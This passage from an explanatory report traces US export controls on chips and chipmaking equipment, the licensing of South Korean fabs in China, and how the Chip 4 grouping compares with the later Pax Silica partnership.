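BIS would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned fabs and would decide on foreign-owned ones case by case. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi were both advanced enough to need licences. From 12 October, Americans also needed permission to support production at such fabs.

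### The foreign direct product rule

Banning only exports from the United States would have achieved little, because TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan. BIS therefore relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an accelerator and orders it from TSMC. US law treats the chip as a direct product of US technology because TSMC's fab contains American tools, even though no American firm is a party to the sale and the chip never enters the United States. If the chip exceeds the performance limits and is going to China, TSMC needs a licence from Washington, whether or not Taiwan's government agrees. If TSMC ignored the rule, it would risk heavy penalties and losing access to American tools and software.

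The method was already familiar in Taiwan from 2020, when the first Trump administration used a version of the rule against the Chinese company Huawei and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had been one of its largest customers.

The rule for advanced chips originally covered shipments to China, but BIS later extended it to dozens of countries and, in January 2025, worldwide. BIS also made foundries responsible for checking their customers. Foundries must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise, and a November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is not on an approved list. The November 2026 rule also formally cancelled most of the Biden administration's "AI Diffusion" system of worldwide licensing but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, according to Morrison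 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Japan and the Netherlands

American toolmakers complained that the October 2022 controls stopped them from selling to advanced Chinese fabs while Tokyo Electron and ASML could still sell to them. Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands rather than try to extend its own rules to the two companies' machines, which would have caused a serious dispute with both allies. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms.

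Japan and the Netherlands then changed their own laws. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in March 2023 and brought them into force on 23 July. The Netherlands, which had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, published its new rules in June. From 1 September, they required licences for some deposition equipment and for the more advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. Neither country's regulation named China as its target.

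Japan's consent later brought it a practical advantage. In December 2024 BIS created a foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment and exempted equipment shipped from Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries. South Korea and Taiwan were not on the list, so they had to follow an American rule from which Japan was exempt. The difference depended on arrangements made outside the Chip 4.

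### South Korean plants in China

South Korean chipmakers needed relief from the equipment rule almost immediately, because chip plants depend on a steady supply of spare parts and replacement tools. In October 2022 the United States gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year authorisations for their Chinese plants. TSMC received one for its plant in Nanjing.

These authorisations kept the plants running but left their future uncertain. On 23 February 2023, a week after the group's video meeting, Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, said in Washington that the United States would probably cap the level of technology the South Korean companies could reach in China. Nobody is known to have raised the matter at the meeting.

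BIS adopted a more stable solution in October 2023, after talks between Washington and Seoul. It expanded Samsung's and SK Hynix's status as validated end users (VEU), which let named plants receive listed American goods without a licence for each shipment. The status covered most equipment, but not extreme ultraviolet tools. It had no expiry date and allowed the companies to plan several years ahead.

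On 29 August 2025 the second Trump administration's Commerce Department called the companies' validated end-user (VEU) status a "Biden-era loophole" and announced that it would end after 120 days, on 31 December. The department said it would license what the companies needed to run their existing fabs in China but did not intend to license expansion or better technology. It expected about 1,000 additional licence applications a year. It then replaced VEU status with annual licences, which limit quantities and exclude equipment for upgrades or greater capacity (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*).

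American subsidies came with separate limits on chipmakers' expansion in China. The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022, provided $39 billion for building and equipping fabs in the United States. Recipients had to promise not to expand advanced chip production substantially in China for ten years. The Commerce Department's final rule of September 2023 capped increases in an existing plant's capacity at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent for older types of chip. Samsung later accepted up to $4.7 billion for its fabs in Texas, and SK Hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana.

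A company could avoid the subsidy limits by declining the contract that imposed them, but it had no such choice about the equipment controls. When annual licences replaced an open-ended status, the US government could reconsider every year how two of South Korea's largest companies ran their plants.

### High-bandwidth memory

By 2024 Huawei and other Chinese companies were designing their own accelerators and needed HBM for them. On 2 December 2024 BIS added HBM to its controls. The threshold is based on how much data the memory can move per second for each square millimetre of its area, and BIS set it low enough to cover all HBM then in production. The foreign direct product rule also applied, so Samsung and SK Hynix needed American licences to sell South Korean HBM to China.

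The Chip 4 might have had the most to discuss on HBM. All three major producers were based in South Korea and the United States, and Taiwan packaged most of the output. A shortage would have affected the United States first because Nvidia and the big cloud companies were based there. But the US government decided on its own what South Korea could sell, and Nvidia arranged its HBM supply through contracts with the producers.

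### Nvidia's H200 in China

The United States then loosened its controls on AI chips. On 8 December 2025, days before the United States launched the Pax Silica partnership on AI supply chains, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is a Hopper chip, two generations older than Rubin, but it scores about 15,800 on the BIS scale, more than three times the 2022 threshold. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales of the product.

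The testing requirement also gave the government a way to collect the 25 per cent of sales it wanted. Because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports, Nvidia had to bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff, before sending them on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes this route as a loophole that infuriated supporters of tougher controls.

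In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s in August under individual licences, but most of the roughly 100,000 chips that Washington had reportedly allowed each company had to stay outside the mainland.

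Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November 2026 that the company had since stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). She said it had sold China $2.4 billion of them in the third quarter, which was about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue for the quarter.

The United States was meanwhile restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for such chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk of diversion.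 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) attributes the rule's drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a partner government that had consulted only BIS might not have reached the officials who wrote it.

Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM. The H200 decision therefore also allowed Nvidia to send China a kind of memory that South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix could not sell there separately without a licence.

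### The dispute over SK Hynix's Dalian plant

In 2020 SK Hynix agreed to buy Intel's NAND business, including a fab in Dalian, for $9 billion. It took control shortly before the United States introduced the October 2022 controls. SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, now wants to install more equipment at the Dalian fab. In 2026 Solidigm was also planning to build two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, and said it needed the income from greater production in Dalian to help pay for them.

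AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) describes nearly ten meetings between Solidigm and the Commerce Department from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kessler seemed enthusiastic about the New York investment at first, but by late October Kessler was insisting that he did not want more American tools in China to upgrade or expand capacity. Solidigm replied that it would only be filling an existing empty cleanroom. That would still have let the plant make more chips, so the department's objection was consistent with its August 2025 announcement. The department never formally refused the licence. Solidigm also needed a waiver from the Treasury, which was waiting for Commerce, and a separate licence to maintain the Dalian plant in 2027.

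Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026, having still not received the licences, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The office of New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". One of Reuters' sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. Prices fell across all product lines in November, and SK Hynix had suspended plans to list Solidigm on the stock market in October. The licence dispute probably made a risky investment harder to justify, but the plan might have failed even without the dispute.

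The case shows a conflict in American policy that Park (2026) had identified in October in *SK Hynix’s China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*: Washington wanted South Korean companies to build in the United States while restricting plants in China that could help them afford it. The contrast with Nvidia made this harder for Seoul to accept. Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. At the time, Nvidia was selling AI accelerators to China, while a South Korean company could not get tools to make storage chips there. The distinction can be defended because a fab, unlike a chip, adds to China's production for years, but an H200 is much more useful for training AI than storage chips are.

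### Whether the group was a tool of export control

Washington settled every measure described above alone or in talks outside the Chip 4. Many observers in 2022 had expected the four governments to use the group to agree on controls against China, but American officials insisted that it was separate from such controls, and its activities support their account. Export controls were not on its agenda in February 2023. To coordinate controls, the four would have needed a common list of goods and some agreement about licences, and nobody has reported a draft of either.

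This is weaker evidence about what Washington originally wanted. It may have hoped to add controls once the group was established, then given up when it saw how nervous Seoul was. The partners also had reason to doubt that the two subjects would stay separate. In the autumn of 2021 the Commerce Department asked chipmakers for data on their stocks, orders and customers to help it understand the shortage. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC sent information but withheld details about individual customers. An early warning system would have needed similar data, and the department that might have received it also enforced the export controls.

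Washington's own rules made the group largely unnecessary for restricting China. Those rules already bound TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, so the consent of Taiwan and South Korea was useful but not required. The United States did need the consent of Japan and the Netherlands, which it obtained in a smaller meeting with those two countries. But this explains only part of the group's inactivity. The foreign direct product rule can block sales to China, but it does not serve the purposes Washington publicly gave for the group, which were to warn companies such as carmakers of shortages and to keep governments from outbidding each other with subsidies.

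The other argument is that the controls made the partners, especially South Korea, warier of joining anything the United States led. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks imposing heavy costs on the companies whose cooperation it needs, and notes that China's Global Times quickly used the Dalian dispute to urge those companies to resist American pressure. This explanation does not fit the events of 2022 and 2023 well, because Seoul was hesitating months before the October controls and still took part in the video meeting four months after them.

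Wariness more convincingly explains why South Korea did not ask for further meetings. After October 2022, its most urgent chip issue with Washington was getting permission to keep its plants in China running, which only the Commerce Department could grant. Taiwan had the same problem on a smaller scale, since TSMC's Nanjing plant also went from a temporary authorisation to VEU status and then to an annual licence. Seoul and Taipei could have used the group to ask together for longer and more predictable terms, but neither is known to have tried.

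## Later arrangements, from three-way talks to Pax Silica

After February 2023, the United States continued to pursue the Chip 4's aims through other channels. It joined a 14-country agreement on supply chains, held three-way talks with Japan and South Korea, and made a separate investment deal with each of its three partners. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a much larger partnership on AI supply chains. Of these arrangements, Taiwan is a full party only to its own deal with Washington.

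### The Indo-Pacific supply-chain agreement

The 14 members of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, which Washington had launched without Taiwan in 2022, signed a supply chain agreement in November 2023 that took effect the following February. The members include the United States, Japan and South Korea, along with India, Australia and most of the larger economies of Southeast Asia.

The agreement was meant to secure supplies, and it created a permanent system similar to the early warning system that the Chip 4 had discussed. Its Supply Chain Council plans ahead for critical goods, and its Crisis Response Network lets a government facing a shortage call the others together. South Korea became chair of the network in 2024, with Japan as vice-chair, which shows that Seoul was willing to lead a warning body that had many members but did not include Taiwan.

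In September 2024 the council set up teams for semiconductors, chemicals and battery minerals. Nobody has reported that the semiconductor team or the network has dealt with a chip shortage. Taiwan's absence limits what they could do. A member might learn early about trouble at a packaging plant in Malaysia, but it would have no official channel for news about TSMC's fabs.

### Early warning after Camp David

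President Biden, President Yoon and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, met at Camp David on 18 August 2023, five months after Japan and South Korea had settled their dispute over chip chemicals. They agreed to try out an early warning system of their own. Selected embassies would exchange information about priority goods, and the governments would set up a way to alert each other quickly to disruptions. The White House gave critical minerals and rechargeable batteries as examples of priority goods, so chips were not the main focus at first.

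The three countries' commerce and industry ministers met in Washington in June 2024. They named chips and batteries as priorities and planned to meet every year. By April 2025, all three leaders who had met at Camp David had left office. No warning from the pilot has become public, but this is weak evidence that the pilot failed, because governments would normally share such warnings in confidence.

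These talks carried more political weight than the Chip 4 ever did, because the three heads of government could meet and sign a joint statement, which they could not have done with Taiwan's president.

### Bilateral investment deals

The second Trump administration used tariffs to bring chip production to the United States. It negotiated with each partner separately and offered lower tariffs in return for investment:

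- Japan agreed in 2025 to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States, with semiconductors among the eligible sectors.
- South Korea agreed in November 2025 to invest $350 billion, of which $150 billion was for shipbuilding.
- Taiwan's deal of January 2026 was the most closely tied to chips. Taiwanese technology companies would invest $250 billion, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit.

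Under the Taiwanese deal, a company building a fab in the United States may import chips free of the special chip tariff during construction, up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

The deals served the aim of spreading production more widely, at least from the American point of view. They did little to advance the subsidy coordination that Washington had proposed in 2022, because each partner was now bargaining for better terms than its neighbours. South Korea obtained a promise that tariffs on its chips would be no worse than those on chips from any economy with at least as much chip trade, which in practice meant Taiwan.

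So far the deals have mostly produced pledges. Taiwan's $250 billion pledge included $100 billion that TSMC had already promised in 2025, and SK Hynix's American subsidiary has dropped its plan for New York.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired it. According to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, seven countries signed a declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Asia Times reported that the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part without signing, though some accounts include them among the signatories.

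The declaration is about two pages long, and its full text appears with the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on every level of the technology supply chain, from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to AI models and software. They intend to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and strengthen investment screening. The declaration sets no targets or deadlines and does not create a secretariat.

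Chips are therefore only one of the many subjects Pax Silica covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the Indian press had taken it for a semiconductor club, while the State Department had always presented it as more about AI. The Chip 4 was concerned with chips of every kind, including the older ones whose shortage had stopped car factories. A carmaker's chip shortage could still come up in Pax Silica, but the declaration is not mainly about such shortages.

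Export controls, which the four left off their agenda in February 2023, are now openly part of the discussion. Helberg told Politico, as quoted by Asia Times, that the members had committed to a process for "aligning our export controls". The declaration is worded more cautiously. Its signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, which leaves each government free to set its own policy.

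NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a harsher version of the text. In it, the dependencies are "coercive" rather than "excessive", and the signatories promise to protect their technology from "countries or entities of concern" and to build "only" trusted data networks. None of this wording is in the Japanese copy or the identical text of the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The harsher version is probably an earlier draft. If so, some governments must have wanted the wording that pointed most clearly at China removed before they signed.

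### From seven signatories to 25

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026 and India in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway followed between March and May. Another ten countries brought the total to 24 in the week of the second summit, held in Washington on 25 and 26 June, according to the State Department list described in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

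The European Union signed the same week, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), but it is not included in the total of 24, which covers only countries. Italy signed at the end of July. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August, and no later signature has been found. Lithuania may be next, since the Lithuanian government's *Pažyma dėl bendradarbiavimo su Jungtinėmis Amerikos Valstijomis* (2026), a note dated 28 August, contains a proposal to join.

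Higher totals usually include the EU and the Netherlands. The Dutch position matters because the Netherlands is home to ASML, whose chipmaking machines the Chip 4 could not have secured either. The Netherlands became a "non-signing partner" a few days after the first summit. Some lists call it a signatory, but the total comes to 24 only if it is excluded.

Taiwan also participates only partly. It attended the first summit as a guest, and Startmag reported in June that it had endorsed the declaration's principles in a separate joint statement without becoming a formal signatory. This arrangement links Taipei to the partnership while letting the other governments avoid signing a document with it. Taiwan's position is weaker than it was in the Chip 4, where it was one of only four participants and Washington could not have replaced it.

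At the second summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. According to MLex, they committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A country's support for that statement is weak evidence of how far it will cooperate on chips.

### Projects, money and the San Francisco Declaration

The first infrastructure project is an industrial zone of about 16 square kilometres in New Clark City in the Philippines, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. The State Department announced it in April 2026. In May, a Philippine official said Washington had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for American personnel to have diplomatic immunity. Helberg denied seeking immunity. Farmers' groups objected to the loss of land, and in November tens of thousands of people were protesting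 against the plan, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

The funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica Fund that would support minerals, manufacturing and chip infrastructure. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department invited bids for a system to verify cargo, beginning in Panama, with up to $50 million available, but the official listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as zero. Bureaucracy Times found no confirmed recipient by mid-November, but said its search could have missed one.

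On 15 November 2026 ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the first ten signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, namely the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, described the new declaration's aim as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

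The ten signatories proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The supply-chain group could take up the early warning that the Chip 4 had discussed, and the technology-security group could take up the controls that the Chip 4 had avoided. Japan and South Korea would sit in both groups, but Taiwan did not sign the declaration. It is too early to judge the groups because the declaration does not specify how the governments will carry out their promises.

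### How Pax Silica compares with the Chip 4

| | Chip 4 | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 25 countries and the EU, including the United States, Japan and South Korea |
| Taiwan's status | Full participant, in meetings hosted by AIT | Guest that supports the principles but has not signed |
| Legal force | None; no founding text published | Non-binding declaration |
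| Agenda | Chip supply, chiefly early warning of shortages | AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and models |
| Treatment of China | Excluded, but not discussed in February 2023 | Not named in the declaration; Helberg speaks openly of competing with it |
| Known results | Two video meetings and a proposed warning system | Two summits, further declarations, proposed working groups and a planned industrial zone |

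American officials have presented Pax Silica as new. Helberg told Politico that "there is no grouping today" in which the partners could discuss the AI economy and competition with China. The declaration does not mention the Chip 4. Analysts, however, have linked the two. Asia Times, for example, wrote that Pax Silica formalises a chip and AI alliance that Washington had been building under three successive administrations.

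The analysts have a good case for calling Pax Silica a successor to Chip 4 in its broad purpose, and three of the four original participants are in both. But "successor" overstates the continuity. A different administration set up Pax Silica nearly three years after the last known Chip 4 meeting, and Taiwan, the largest maker of advanced logic chips, went from a central role to a peripheral one.

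### Critics and defenders

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a Washington think-tank, lists the usual complaints: the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. Another ORF America article, *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, calls the first choice of partners "a bit haphazard".

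The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* objects that, although signatories are to get "concierge" help in buying American AI products, foreign companies appear ineligible to join the consortia that sell them under the US government's AI export programme. This makes the arrangement less attractive to a country like South Korea, which wants to sell its own chips in such packages and not only buy American ones.

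Bean nonetheless considers Pax Silica the best-placed grouping of its kind. The State Department defends it as a "positive-sum" partnership that helps its members compete and does not aim to isolate anyone. Neither reply really addresses the vagueness.

That seems a more serious problem than the lack of legal force. The January 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment was also informal, yet Japan and the Netherlands acted on it because each knew which machines it was supposed to control. The Pax Silica Declaration gives no government a comparable task. But fewer governments would probably have signed a more demanding text, and South Korea might not have been one of them.

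### Why South Korea signed

South Korea agreed only to a preliminary meeting of the Chip 4 in 2022, but it joined Pax Silica at the first opportunity in 2025. A friendlier attitude to Washington does not explain the change, because Yoon, who hesitated over the Chip 4, was more pro-American than his successor, Lee Jae Myung, who had promised better relations with China.

Asia Times writes that South Korea signed because doing so helped keep the Trump administration happy and provided a platform for its own industrial policy. Two days before the summit, Lee's government had presented a strategy that included ten new chip factories and a tenfold expansion of the country's chip-design sector.

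The first reason is probably the stronger, because Seoul needed a lot from Washington that winter. It had agreed its investment deal only a month earlier, and the open-ended US permission for Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants was due to end 19 days after the summit. Both companies needed licences to replace it.

Signing also carried less risk than joining the Chip 4 would have. Taiwan was not a signatory, so Seoul did not have to worry as much about the one-China question. South Korea was one of several countries from different regions, which made it harder for Beijing to single out. The declaration did not ask Samsung to share technology with TSMC. American export controls already limited what South Korean companies could do in China, whether or not Seoul signed.

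China's export controls had meanwhile given chip-producing countries a reason to cooperate. Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths, which go into chips and magnets, and Fortune (2025) put China's share of the world's processed supply at 90 per cent. South Korea had mainly feared losing China as a customer in 2022, but by 2025 it also had to consider its supply of minerals from China. A partnership that covered minerals could help more with that than a forum about chips.

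### China's response

Chinese criticism of Pax Silica resembles what Beijing said about the Chip 4. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and make the signatories' own companies lose markets. It did not threaten retaliation or name Japan or South Korea.

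China restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses in January 2026, less than a month after the first summit. But it attributed the restrictions to remarks about Taiwan by Sanae Takaichi, who was by then prime minister.

Beijing also proposed an alternative in 2025, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August 2026 the press reported on a State Department letter warning Pax Silica partners against also joining Chinese AI initiatives. The warning went further than anything Washington is known to have asked of the Chip 4's members, and it put pressure on countries such as Singapore and Kazakhstan, which have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization. Singapore still signed the San Francisco Declaration three months later, so Washington does not seem to have enforced the warning strictly.
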